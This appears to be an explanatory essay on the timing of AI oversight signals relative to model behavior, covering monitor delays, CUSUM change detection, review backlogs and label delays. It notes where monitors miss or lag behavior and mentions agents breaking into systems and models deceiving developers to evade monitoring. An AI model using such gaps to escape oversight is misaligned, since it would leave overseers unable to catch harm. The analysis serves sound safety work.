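# Whether oversight signals that usually lag AI behavior can lead it during rare shocks

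## Oversight signals, model behavior and the delay between them

An oversight signal is any observation from which the people responsible for an AI system or an online platform learn what it is doing. Examples include user complaints, flags from software that scores conversations for abuse, and audit findings. Companies depend on such signals because testing before release covers only the failures that testers thought to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how companies and regulators handle AI failures, points out that real use can bring out other failures through deliberate attacks, unplanned uses and behavior that emerges only after release.

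Oversight signals usually come after the behavior they concern. A model gives a bad answer, and it may give the same answer to other people before somebody notices. This order is less certain in a rare emergency. The delay could grow because reviewers have too many alerts to read, or shrink because the behavior is so conspicuous. A warning could also arrive before the behavior.

### How an observation becomes an action

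User reports depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it, either directly to the company or through the police or the press. Anyone can report a GPT (a customized version of ChatGPT built by a user) directly to OpenAI, and automated systems and a trained team then review the report, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, the company's own data may not show it at all, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detection then depends entirely on the people affected.

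*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records and found that people, rather than automated monitors, detected 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services. The generative AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate, partly because staff often had to pass a human report from one team to another. Most of these incidents were degraded performance or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output from a model, so the figures are better evidence about reliability than about misconduct.

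A classifier is a model that scores content or actions and flags those above a threshold. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, each a version of the company's Claude model that checks for one type of violation during the conversation. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. "Monitor" is a broader term for any automated system that checks an AI system's outputs, reasoning or actions, live or afterwards. Companies commonly combine fast filters during the conversation, slower and more expensive classifiers for whatever the filters flag, and offline monitors that periodically check pooled logs.

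A person is supposed to review what monitors flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for suspected violence. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation, its context and the account's earlier behavior. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a violation that warrants a ban, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. If the danger to others looks imminent and credible, the company notifies the police. Elsewhere, there are too many flags for people to review this thoroughly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's offline monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people read about 50 of them, after other AI systems have filtered and summarized the rest.

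An audit is a planned examination of a system, its records or its safeguards, by the company or outsiders. Auditors usually put their findings in a report, and managers or regulators decide what to do about them. When auditors search stored records for behavior everyone missed at the time, the audit is a retrospective review.

### The chain of dates

Judging whether a signal was early or late requires dates, and public health has more practice at dating events than the AI industry. In *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues (2025) used 11 milestones to time 81 disease outbreaks in Uganda. The milestones cover predictive alerts, detection, response and the outbreak's end. They need not occur in a fixed order, and not every outbreak has all of them.

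Seven dates are enough for AI systems and platforms. The table's right-hand column follows an invented case in which a faulty update leads a chatbot to tell people who missed a pill to take a double dose.

| Date | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | An earlier event that makes the behavior more likely, or is a smaller instance of it | Friday: two answers in an internal test recommend a double dose |
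| Onset | The behavior begins | Monday, 9:00: the update goes live and the first user gets the advice |
| First observation | A person or system first records the behavior | 9:40: a pharmacist reads such an answer and reports it |
| Alert | A signal reaches someone, or some system, able to act | 10:00: several more reports come in and the software pages an engineer |
| Decision | Someone chooses what to do | 12:00: engineers withdraw the update |
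| Harm | The damage occurs | 20:00: a user who read the advice that morning takes a double dose and collapses |
| Disclosure | People outside the company learn of it | Thursday: the company publishes an account |

A signal's lag is how long after the onset of a named behavior or harm it appears, and its lead is how long before. The alert at 10:00 lags the bad advice by an hour and leads the collapse by ten hours, so a claim that the warning came early needs to specify which event it preceded. If a tester had flagged the two odd answers on Friday, that flag would have led Monday's onset but lagged the test answers themselves.

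The example also separates two delays that people often confuse. The detection delay, from onset to first alert, was one hour, and the response delay, from that alert to an action that limits the harm, was two hours. The engineers acted eight hours before the collapse but did not prevent it, because withdrawing the update did not retract the advice already given.

Industrial safety has had the same problem with terminology. Oil and chemical companies sort their safety statistics into "leading" and "lagging" indicators, and Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, asked what the lagging ones lag behind. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an inquiry panel classified unexpected releases of dangerous material as lagging indicators, although a release comes after the failure of whatever held the material in and before any resulting fire. Hopkins also found three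 inconsistent ways of distinguishing leading from lagging indicators in a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. A safety alarm that fails a routine test is a leading indicator under two of them and a lagging one under the third.

Onset also needs a careful definition. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a study of outbreaks and other health threats in five countries, dates the start of an outbreak differently depending on whether the disease is always present. If it is, the outbreak emerges on the date when cases rise above the baseline by a preset amount. If it is not, the outbreak emerges when the first linked patient develops symptoms. Much the same distinction applies to AI behavior. Flattery and spam occur every day at some rate, so their onset in a crisis has to be a rise above that rate, whereas the first break-in by an AI agent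 is an onset by itself.

The threshold chosen to mark the onset of a behavior can make a signal appear to lead when it doesn't. If onset is the day complaints double, a complaint from the day before counts as leading, even though it follows a real instance of the behavior. The threshold therefore has to be set before anyone looks at when the signals came. Whether a signal leads also depends on where onset is measured. Fieldhouse and colleagues report that Uganda took preventive action against COVID-19 three days before it detected its first case, so the action led local detection but lagged the pandemic.

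Official records of AI incidents are still imprecise on these points. The European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them, so the "end" might be the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report mainly arises after harm has happened, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. California's SB 53 also covers some earlier events, including when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

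### Why signals usually lag

The simplest reason oversight signals usually lag behavior is that most are calculated from behavior that has already occurred. A classifier, for example, needs text or an action to score. Even a classifier that flags a user's request before the model answers can only do so after the user has made the request.

Some behavior also can't be detected from a single instance. OpenAI observes that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation. To detect influence campaigns and similar misuse, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for the whole account, which can work only once there are enough interactions to summarize. Disease surveillance gives an idea of the resulting delay. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* compared statistical alarms and found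 that the one needing the smallest share of an outbreak's cases before it went off still needed 41% of them. That method was a running average that gives recent data more weight.

User reports lag behavior because someone has to come across the behavior, recognize it as wrong and bother to report it. Recognition is the hard part with a chatbot, since people often ask questions because they don't know the answer. Outcomes also take time to show. CCOHS's *Health and Safety Programs*, guidance from Canada's occupational safety center, attributes this limitation to lagging indicators in general.

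Audits follow a schedule, so their findings can lag behind model behavior. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier. Retrospective reviews can lag by much more. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January in stored transcripts.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay in oversight into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to remedy. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, these took 15 minutes, three minutes and 2.5 hours. At Anthropic, human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, which may be fast enough to study trends but is far too slow to stop an agent while it is working.

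### Routine periods and shocks

A routine period is a period of ordinary traffic that a company used to set its thresholds, staffing and baselines. For instance, Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity by comparing it with typical usage, which the routine period defines. A shock is a rare, high-stakes episode in which behavior or traffic departs sharply from what the monitoring was tuned on. A harm that builds slowly for years within the normal range of traffic is not a shock, even if it is very serious.

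Researchers can describe a typical delay between model behavior and oversight signals in routine periods, but shocks are so rare that the evidence on them consists of single cases with their dates. Hopkins argues that a count of events measures safety only if there are enough events to calculate a rate; a refinery can go years without a disaster, and one disaster does not establish a trend.

The cases fall into three kinds. The first is a faulty model update, which changes the model itself for everyone who receives it. Its onset is easy to date because the company's release log should record it, but its effects may be scattered across a very large number of conversations.

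An outside event, such as an attack or a war, changes what people do. They post footage, or make requests they had no reason to make the week before. Here the behavior is the users', and the company's records don't include the event that caused it. A platform's alert may lead the spread of a video but lag the attack it shows.

The third kind is an AI agent acting outside its limits. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools rather than only answering questions. Its behavior is a sequence of actions, often recorded in a log, and the first forbidden step may come minutes before the damage. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the agent can keep working at machine speed until someone intervenes.

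### The question

For a given signal and kind of behavior, D is the time of the first alert minus the time of onset, so it is positive when the signal lags the behavior and negative when it leads. D is normally positive in routine periods. In a shock it may grow, shrink but stay above zero, or fall below zero, and only the last is a timing reversal. The signal and the kind of behavior must be the same when comparing routine periods with shocks, because a fast classifier in a crisis will alert sooner after onset than a slow complaints desk on a quiet day, even if neither has changed.

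Even if D were negative, we would need separate evidence on whether anyone acted on the alert and on whether anyone could have told it from a false alarm when it came.

D also does not measure whether monitoring catches the behavior at all, because a delay can be calculated only for behavior that somebody eventually found. A monitor that catches one violation in ten, always within a minute, has a shorter average delay than one that catches all ten within the hour, but most people would prefer the second. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the time to review and repair separately from the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss.

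False alarms can make a monitor look faster than it is, because one that fires every hour will precede every incident. The disease-surveillance comparison accounted for this by weighting speed by accuracy, because a rapid false alarm is worth little. Methods that combined several alarms were generally slightly slower than single alarms, but with this weighting they did about as well as the fastest single alarm.

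## What lets a signal come before the behavior

People use "early warning" to describe several outcomes, most of which are not timing reversals. The earlier example of the faulty chatbot update can illustrate four of these outcomes.

If the first alert had come ten minutes after the update instead of an hour, it would still have come after the bad advice, though with a shorter delay. The actual alert came before the harm but after the behavior. Only a flag on Friday's test answers would have come before the behavior and made D negative. A signal can also move in the wrong direction. If the updated chatbot sounded more confident, complaints might fall on Monday morning, and a manager would conclude that the update had improved the service.

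A detector can score well without giving early warning. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes, and set the thresholds so that about 5% of normal responses would trigger an alarm. They timed alarms relative to the first token (a word or part of one) of the first loop. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before that point on two models, Apertus and Llama, but 44 to 108 tokens after it on a third, Mistral. Yet the probes scored nearly perfectly on all three models by the usual measure, which is based on whole responses and doesn't account for when the alarm came. A rule that fires only when a response hits the length limit, long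 after the loop has begun, also scored nearly perfectly.

Internal activity can also change at the same time as the behavior. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as giving risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Their monitor checked the model's internal activity every 10 training steps, and they called a model dangerous once more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. In the 24 runs that crossed this threshold, the monitor fired before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. Because the median lead was zero, they recommend the monitor as a lightweight way to decide when to run more intensive tests.

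### The argument for a timing reversal

The argument has three premises:

1. Shocks have precursors.
2. The signal registers those precursors.
3. Someone could tell them from routine noise at the time.

If all three are true, the signal can lead the shock. For the timing to have reversed, the same signal must also lag the same kind of behavior in routine periods. Both could happen if ordinary failures start without any build-up while large ones grow out of smaller ones. For example, a complaint about a few wrong answers could come before thousands of them, while a complaint about a single wrong answer can only come after it. The argument for a reversal therefore depends on shocks building up more than ordinary failures do.

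### Whether shocks have precursors

Research on abrupt shifts in ecosystems offers the best-developed support for the first premise. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this research in *Nature* in 2009, and Dakos adapted the review as a chapter of the thesis *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011). Some systems have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small push moves them into a different state. A clear lake, for example, can turn murky as nutrients build up. As a system nears the threshold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect ecologists call critical slowing down.

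Dakos gives a simple example in which the state x of a system changes at the rate

dx/dt = γ(x − a)(x − b), where γ is positive and a is less than b.

The state a is stable. A small displacement ε from it changes at the rate −γ(b − a)ε, so the displacement shrinks exponentially, and more slowly when the gap between a and b is smaller. As conditions worsen, the gap closes, and when it reaches zero the system no longer recovers. If γ is 1, a displacement halves in about 0.7 units of time when the gap is 1, but in about 7 units when the gap is 0.1. Because the effects of each disturbance last longer, they add to the effects of later ones. Each measurement becomes more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation), and the measurements spread out more (rising variance). An observer can look for both changes without knowing what is wrong with the system.

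*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a test on a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilize the food web and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the shift was complete. The food web was already reorganizing when the signs appeared, so they did not necessarily come before the shift began.

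The main objection is that some shifts happen without any build-up. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, considered systems that jump purely by chance. One of their simulations has a single stable state and no tipping point:

dX = −αX dt + σ dB.

The model has one term that pulls the system back toward zero and another that adds random noise. Of 20,000 simulated histories, those selected for an unusually large excursion tended to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because a rare run of pushes in one direction produces the same pattern as growing fragility. Rising variance therefore doesn't prove that a system has become more fragile.

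Boettiger and Hastings also show that chance excursions are fast. The typical wait for an excursion of size L grows in proportion to exp(L²/σ²), but its duration grows only as log(L/σ). Raising L/σ from 2 to 4 makes the wait about 160,000 times longer but only doubles the duration. The most extreme excursions would therefore give little more notice than moderate ones.

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe other exceptions. Some systems shift under a large outside force without slowing down first, and others slow down but then change smoothly. In one model of a prey population, the variance falls as predation approaches the level that wipes out the prey, so anyone watching for rising variance would be falsely reassured.

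Defenders of the premise can reply that it only needs to hold for shocks that develop over time, and that some AI failures do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models to write insecure code and tested them every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before emergent misalignment appeared. A developer who tested at each stage could have stopped training after a model had learned most of the task but before it became misaligned. But learning the task was not itself a warning, since a model can do that without becoming misaligned.

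### Whether the signal registers them

Even when a precursor exists, monitoring may miss it by measuring the wrong variable or collecting too little data. Boettiger and colleagues cite a model of young animals, adults and predators in which the warning signs appear only in the number of young, and only if random disturbances affect the young alone. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, simulated the collapse of honeybee colonies. The simulated colonies did recover more slowly from disturbances before collapse, but detecting this took longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. The idealized case in which every indicator became statistically significant used 10,000 days of data, or more than 27 years.

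Shocks add a further difficulty because, by definition, they differ from what the monitoring was tuned on. De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on prompts from sources left out of training. The simplest Llama probe still caught almost every loop, but its first alarm came before the onset in only 20% of the loops it flagged, compared with 59% on familiar kinds of prompts. Its median alarm went from leading the loop to lagging it, the opposite of a lagging signal beginning to lead. Part of the drop may be due to the threshold, which was stricter on the new prompts, where fewer than 1% of normal responses triggered an alarm.

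Overseers can measure a monitor's weakness on unfamiliar material by testing it before a shock, and they can combine signals that miss different things. This helps with gaps someone has thought to test for, but a shock may expose others.

### Whether anyone could tell them from noise

People usually look for precursors after a disaster, and this biases what they find. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that shifted purely by chance. When they selected histories in which a shift had occurred, common warning statistics gave more false positives than usual. An investigator who reads back through logs after an incident has the same problem. Odd entries may look like precursors, but the investigator also needs to know how often similar entries appear when no incident follows.

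In the bee study, hive temperatures showed the expected trends, but these trends barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A simple fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better.

The solution is to set the threshold in advance and compare the monitor with chance. De Negri and colleagues calculated that random alarms that went off in the same share of normal responses as the probes would come before the onset in 25% of the loops they flagged on Apertus and 34% on Llama. For the simplest probes, the figures were 66% and 59%.

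Whether an alert counts as false also depends on how long one waits before judging it. The monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues fired at five checkpoints where the model was still below the 6% line. All five came from runs that later crossed it, so the alerts were early warnings, though the usual scoring counts them as errors.

### A test on evolving graphs

Szandala and Raczkowski tested the whole argument in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, an October 2026 study of graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as accounts and payments. They trained a classifier to sort graphs into two classes, then left it unchanged while the graphs evolved. A second model, the explainer, estimated how much each link mattered to the classifier's decisions. A monitor tracked these estimates and, after an initial calibration, did not need the graphs' correct classes.

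The goal was to predict a loss of coverage. Coverage is the share of cases in which the classifier's set of possible labels contains the right one, and it should be 90%.

In the simulations, the classifier could recognize one class by either of two patterns, A or B. The gradual changes eroded A first and B later. While B remained, the classifier could still answer correctly, but it relied less on A, so the explainer's estimates changed before the answers did. Each run had 130 steps of 64 graphs, and the first 45 steps used ordinary data. Szandala and Raczkowski ran each kind of change 30 times and registered their predictions in advance.

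| Change to the graphs | Median lead over the loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| The links in A thin out | 14.5 steps |
| The points in A disappear | 13 steps |
| New points take over the links in A | 8.5 steps |
| The points in A disappear while irrelevant traffic grows | 8 steps |
| A and B collapse together | 0 steps |

These results are for a monitor with two measures. The original measure tracked how much importance the old links had lost, and it fired 14 steps late when new points took over the links. Szandala and Raczkowski then added a measure of how importance was distributed, so the 8.5-step lead comes from a later repair and is not a confirmed prediction. The original measure also did not fire in any of the 30 runs in which background links became denser, although coverage failed in all of them.

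The reported median time between A ceasing to be useful and the classifier's accuracy falling was 33 steps. The alarm's lead was shorter because the detector had to accumulate evidence before firing, and because coverage fails before accuracy does.

A signal can come before the failure when change is gradual, because time passes between the start of the change and the failure. The median interval was 22 to 44 steps for the gradual changes, but only two steps when both patterns collapsed together. An alarm that responds to the change cannot lead the failure by more than this interval, however good the detector is. Across 150 runs, longer intervals went with longer leads (rank correlation 0.79). *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) found a similar relationship in an acoustics experiment, where the warning time shrank as conditions changed faster.

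The classifier also needed a fallback. In 18 of the 30 models, the classifier could exceed a preset accuracy threshold using B alone. When the points in A disappeared, the alarm came before the behavior in all 18, by a median of 29 steps. In the other 12, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps late.

Szandala and Raczkowski then used real Bitcoin transactions, which the classifier sorted into illicit and legitimate. When they added a gradual change, the alarm fired in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before errors rose, with no false alarms in 15 unchanged streams. But the monitor missed a real shock in the data, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, in all 15 runs. The explainer's estimates moved in the wrong direction. Overall coverage rose slightly, to 93%, while coverage of illicit transactions fell to 8%.

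This is good evidence that a signal can come before the behavior, but weaker evidence that it often does. The simulated classifier usually had a fallback because the researchers built two patterns into the data. The only harmful event they did not create came without warning.

### Three routes to a lead

Detecting smaller instances of a behavior can give warning of a larger one. Dakos notes that seizures too small for the patient to notice can become frequent hours before an epileptic seizure. AI agents can escalate too. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response before its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. An alert about a small instance still comes after that instance and leads only the larger one.

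An overseer can also watch for an outside cause before the system reacts, such as nutrients flowing into a lake that is still clear. But a cause may be present for years without the overseer being able to tell from it when the shift will come. Caribbean coral reefs suffered from overfishing and pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, and seemed to recover from a hurricane in 1981. They collapsed only after a disease killed the sea urchins that had controlled the algae.

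Overseers can also test what a system could do before it acts. Ecologists can disturb a system slightly and time its recovery, and AI companies can test a model before release. But small tests easily miss rare behavior. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of producing one. Across a million requests, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or more than 99.99%.

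In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed this by estimating the probability that each test request would produce the behavior, even if it had not done so yet. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

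In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed past conversations and had a new model write the next response. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations across several models and tracked 20 kinds of bad behavior. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

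Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, so tests before release can miss them. Because these tests come before routine failures as well as shocks, they can give early warning of a shock without any reversal in their usual timing.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot at noon, and the new version immediately starts encouraging users' delusions. User reports and classifiers can only lag, because there are no smaller instances among users beforehand and no outside cause to watch. Only testing could have provided an earlier signal. The company had the new model before noon and could have replayed old conversations through it. But a replay that regenerates one response at a time could miss behavior that appears only in long exchanges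 with real users.

Suppose that an AI agent opens a forbidden file at 1:00, uses a password from it at 1:20 and breaks into another company's system at 1:50. A monitor that takes 15 minutes to flag the first step lags that step but leads the break-in by 35 minutes. If the agent completes all three steps in ten minutes, the same monitor lags all of them. A slow build-up is the most promising case for a timing reversal, because a monitor that lags isolated break-ins could lead one that develops slowly. The reversal still depends on defining the break-in as the behavior in advance. If the behavior is defined as any forbidden action, D is positive in both cases.

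Finally, suppose that an attack is in the news and thousands of people ask a chatbot how to make the weapon. The news can come before the requests, and the company could use that time to add reviewers or tighten thresholds. Although the model hasn't changed, its users have, so the company's usual statistics may be less reliable. Dakos points out that a change in the disturbances acting on a system can distort or cancel the expected warning signs. Forecasts from earlier tests have a similar weakness. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and they note that even data from a trial release does not account for changes over time. If the attacker posts the footage before any journalist reports the attack, the news can help the company prepare only for the copies that follow that first post.

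## Why a shock can shorten or lengthen the delay

When a behavior has no precursor, overseers can detect it only after it begins. A shock can shorten or lengthen the delay before they do. It often produces stronger evidence than an ordinary failure, so an alarm goes off sooner. But detection may take longer if the shock affects only a small part of the traffic or sends reviewers more cases than they can read.

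### How an alarm accumulates evidence

Statisticians call the general problem sequential change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, and the process that produces them changes at some unknown moment. The aim is to detect the change quickly without raising many false alarms. If a classifier normally flags 1 in 1,000 conversations, a single flag is weak evidence of a change. A detector therefore adds up evidence from many observations and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, so the right threshold depends on how many false alarms the overseer will tolerate.

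The best-known procedure is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. As Wang and Xie explain in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the user first specifies what normal data look like and what the data would look like after the change. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Start a score at zero.
2. For each new observation, calculate how many times likelier it is after the change than in normal conditions, and take the natural logarithm.
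3. Add the result to the score. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

Without the reset, the score would fall far below zero during a quiet month, and a new problem would have to raise it back to zero before triggering an alarm.

Suppose flags normally occur in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the overseer wants to detect a doubling. A flag is twice as likely after the change, so each one adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score. A conversation without a flag is slightly less likely after the change, so it subtracts about 0.001. In normal traffic, flags are about 1,000 conversations apart, and the score usually returns to zero before the next one. After a doubling, they are about 500 apart, and the score gains 0.193 on average from one flag to the next.

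### The delay formula

A simple approximation gives the average delay, counted in observations:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / K.

Here γ is the mean number of observations between false alarms, and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence each observation adds after the change. In the example, a gain of 0.193 every 500 conversations makes K about 0.000387. If the overseer tolerates one false alarm per million conversations, ln(γ) is 13.8, so a doubling takes about 35,700 conversations to detect.

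A twentyfold rise is much easier to detect. Each flag now adds about 3.0 to the score, flags come every 50 conversations, and K is 0.0411. The delay falls to about 340 conversations, or roughly seven flags.

But suppose the twentyfold rise affects only 1% of the traffic, such as conversations in one language. If the detector pools all the traffic, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.19 flags per 1,000, and detection takes roughly 800,000 conversations. If the company monitored that language separately, detection would take about 340 conversations in that language, or 34,000 across the whole service. The company could monitor 100 equal streams and still have only one false alarm per million conversations overall, but it would have to choose the right way to divide the traffic before the shock.

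| Change in flags | Rate per 1,000 | K | Delay by the formula | Closer calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in all traffic | 2 | 0.000387 | 35,700 | 12,000 |
| Twentyfold rise in all traffic | 20 | 0.0411 | 340 | 210 |
| Twentyfold rise in 1% of traffic, pooled | 1.19 | 0.000017 | 800,000 | 120,000 |
| Twentyfold rise in 1% of traffic, monitored separately | 20 in that 1% | 0.0411 | 34,000 | 21,000 |

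These figures are illustrative, and the formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. It overstates the delay for faint changes because, when each conversation barely moves the score, false alarms are less frequent at any given threshold and the overseer can set a lower one. The last column allows for this. The differences between the cases become smaller, but a small or diluted change still takes far longer to detect.

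The delay in hours depends on traffic. At 80,000 conversations an hour, the formula gives 15 seconds for the twentyfold rise, 27 minutes for the doubling and ten hours for the diluted rise. A shock that brings in more of the affected conversations shortens these times, while a surge of unrelated traffic dilutes the evidence. At this volume, one false alarm per million conversations means one every 12.5 hours, which is a lot for a team that has to investigate each one.

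Loosening the threshold to allow ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only a sixth, because the formula uses the logarithm of γ. In the closer calculation for the twentyfold rise, it shortens the delay by about a quarter. Stronger evidence per conversation shortens the delay much more.

The detector also has to be tuned to roughly the right size of change. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives an equivalent version of CUSUM for yes-or-no data such as flags. It adds 1 for every flag and subtracts a fixed amount for every observation, so the score tends to rise only when the flag rate exceeds that amount. For a detector tuned to a twentyfold rise, the amount is about 6.4 per 1,000, so a doubling to 2 per 1,000 would leave its score near zero indefinitely. A detector tuned to a doubling would catch the twentyfold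 rise, but after about 1,070 conversations instead of 340. Wang and Xie mention one solution, which is running several CUSUMs at once, each tuned to a different change.

The example also assumes that conversations are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor deployed models with sequential alarms, but points out that real interactions depend on earlier ones. This matters because five flagged conversations in a row from one abusive user would set off the alarm for a twentyfold rise.

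Real detectors can also take far longer than the theoretical minimum. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the formula to passages in which a language model makes things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum average delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the onset, which is about as long as the average made-up passage. They caught fewer than a third of onsets, and including the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

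Most of the gap arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the evidence in its inputs. A simple baseline took 31 tokens. Most of the improvement over it came from scoring each token better, and only about a quarter came from accumulating evidence over time. For a company that wants faster alarms, a better classifier may therefore help more than a better way of adding up its scores.

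### Averaging windows

A simpler kind of alarm compares the average over a recent window with the normal average. Its weakness is that the window still contains old data for some time after a change.

Suppose an alarm goes off when the average flag rate reaches five times its normal level. If the flag rate rises twentyfold, a 24-hour average takes about five hours to reach that threshold, a one-hour average about 13 minutes, and a 45-second average about ten seconds. But at 80,000 conversations an hour, a 45-second window normally contains one flag on average, and about one window in 270 contains five or more by chance, which would cause a false alarm about every three and a half hours.

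Several papers have found this trade-off. *Parity-Skeleton First-Passage Dynamics and Optimal Intervention in Two-Sided Discrete Monitoring Systems* (2026) simulated a health measurement that suddenly became more variable. A 20-day window detected the change after a median of 9 days, and a 120-day window after 47. *Explainable Runtime Dependency Tracking for AI-RAN Conflict Monitoring* (2026), a study of wireless networks that use AI, found that larger windows tended to produce fewer false alarms but reacted later. Larger windows could also mix data from before and after a change, which makes the new situation harder to identify.

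*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested standard monitoring tools on windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images. Detection rates generally improved with window size, although one method did well even with 16 images. The measured times cover only computation. In use, a tool would also have to wait for enough images to fill the window, which could take much longer.

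In the simulations in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), however, window length had a comparatively small effect on the delay, and longer windows increased false alarms. The strength of the change and the amount of evidence the alarm required mattered more. In simulated trading, a monitor that replayed each decision for comparison was about three times as fast as one that only observed decisions, because the comparison removed noise from other inputs. This agrees with the delay formula, in which clearer evidence per observation shortens the delay.

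### Late and scarce labels

Some monitors also need labels, which are verdicts on whether individual cases were really harmful, such as a reviewer's decision or a customer's report that a payment was fraudulent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period". In card fraud, it lasts days or weeks.

Waiting for labels can add directly to the detection delay. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated a classifier that predicts whether technology workers have sought mental health treatment. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, they gradually made one of its main inputs less reliable. With instant labels, an alarm based on wrong positive predictions first went off at step 6. With labels a week late, it first went off at step 10, and with labels a month late, it had not gone off by step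 20. Even with instant labels, the alarm switched off after step 6 and stayed on only from step 10.

Labels may arrive after a short shock is over. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the label delay with the time a change takes. Labels delayed by a quarter of that time still describe the current pattern, but with a delay of twice that time, the pattern that produced a case has disappeared before its label arrives. When the change is instantaneous, the paper treats every delay it tested as unsafe. A company that labels samples of its traffic after a week would learn about an eight-hour wave of misuse too late to stop it.

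The earliest labels can also be misleading. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), statistics from delayed labels are out of date but not biased if the delay and the choice of cases have nothing to do with the model's decision or the correct label, and biased otherwise. If reviewers begin with the most alarming cases in a crisis, as seems sensible, the first labels will make the harm look more common than it is.

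Monitoring something that needs no labels, such as the mix of incoming requests, can avoid the wait. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, using one month as a reference and five later months for monitoring. The label-free measures departed from their usual course in all five months when Solozobov altered the transactions themselves. But relabeling growing numbers of fraudulent transactions as legitimate, with no other change, produced no response in any month, because the measures' inputs stayed the same.

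A faulty chatbot update can create the same blind spot. The answers get worse but users' questions don't change, so a monitor that checks only the questions can't detect the problem. Complaints can reveal it, but according to Solozobov, complaint and manual review rates lag by days to weeks.

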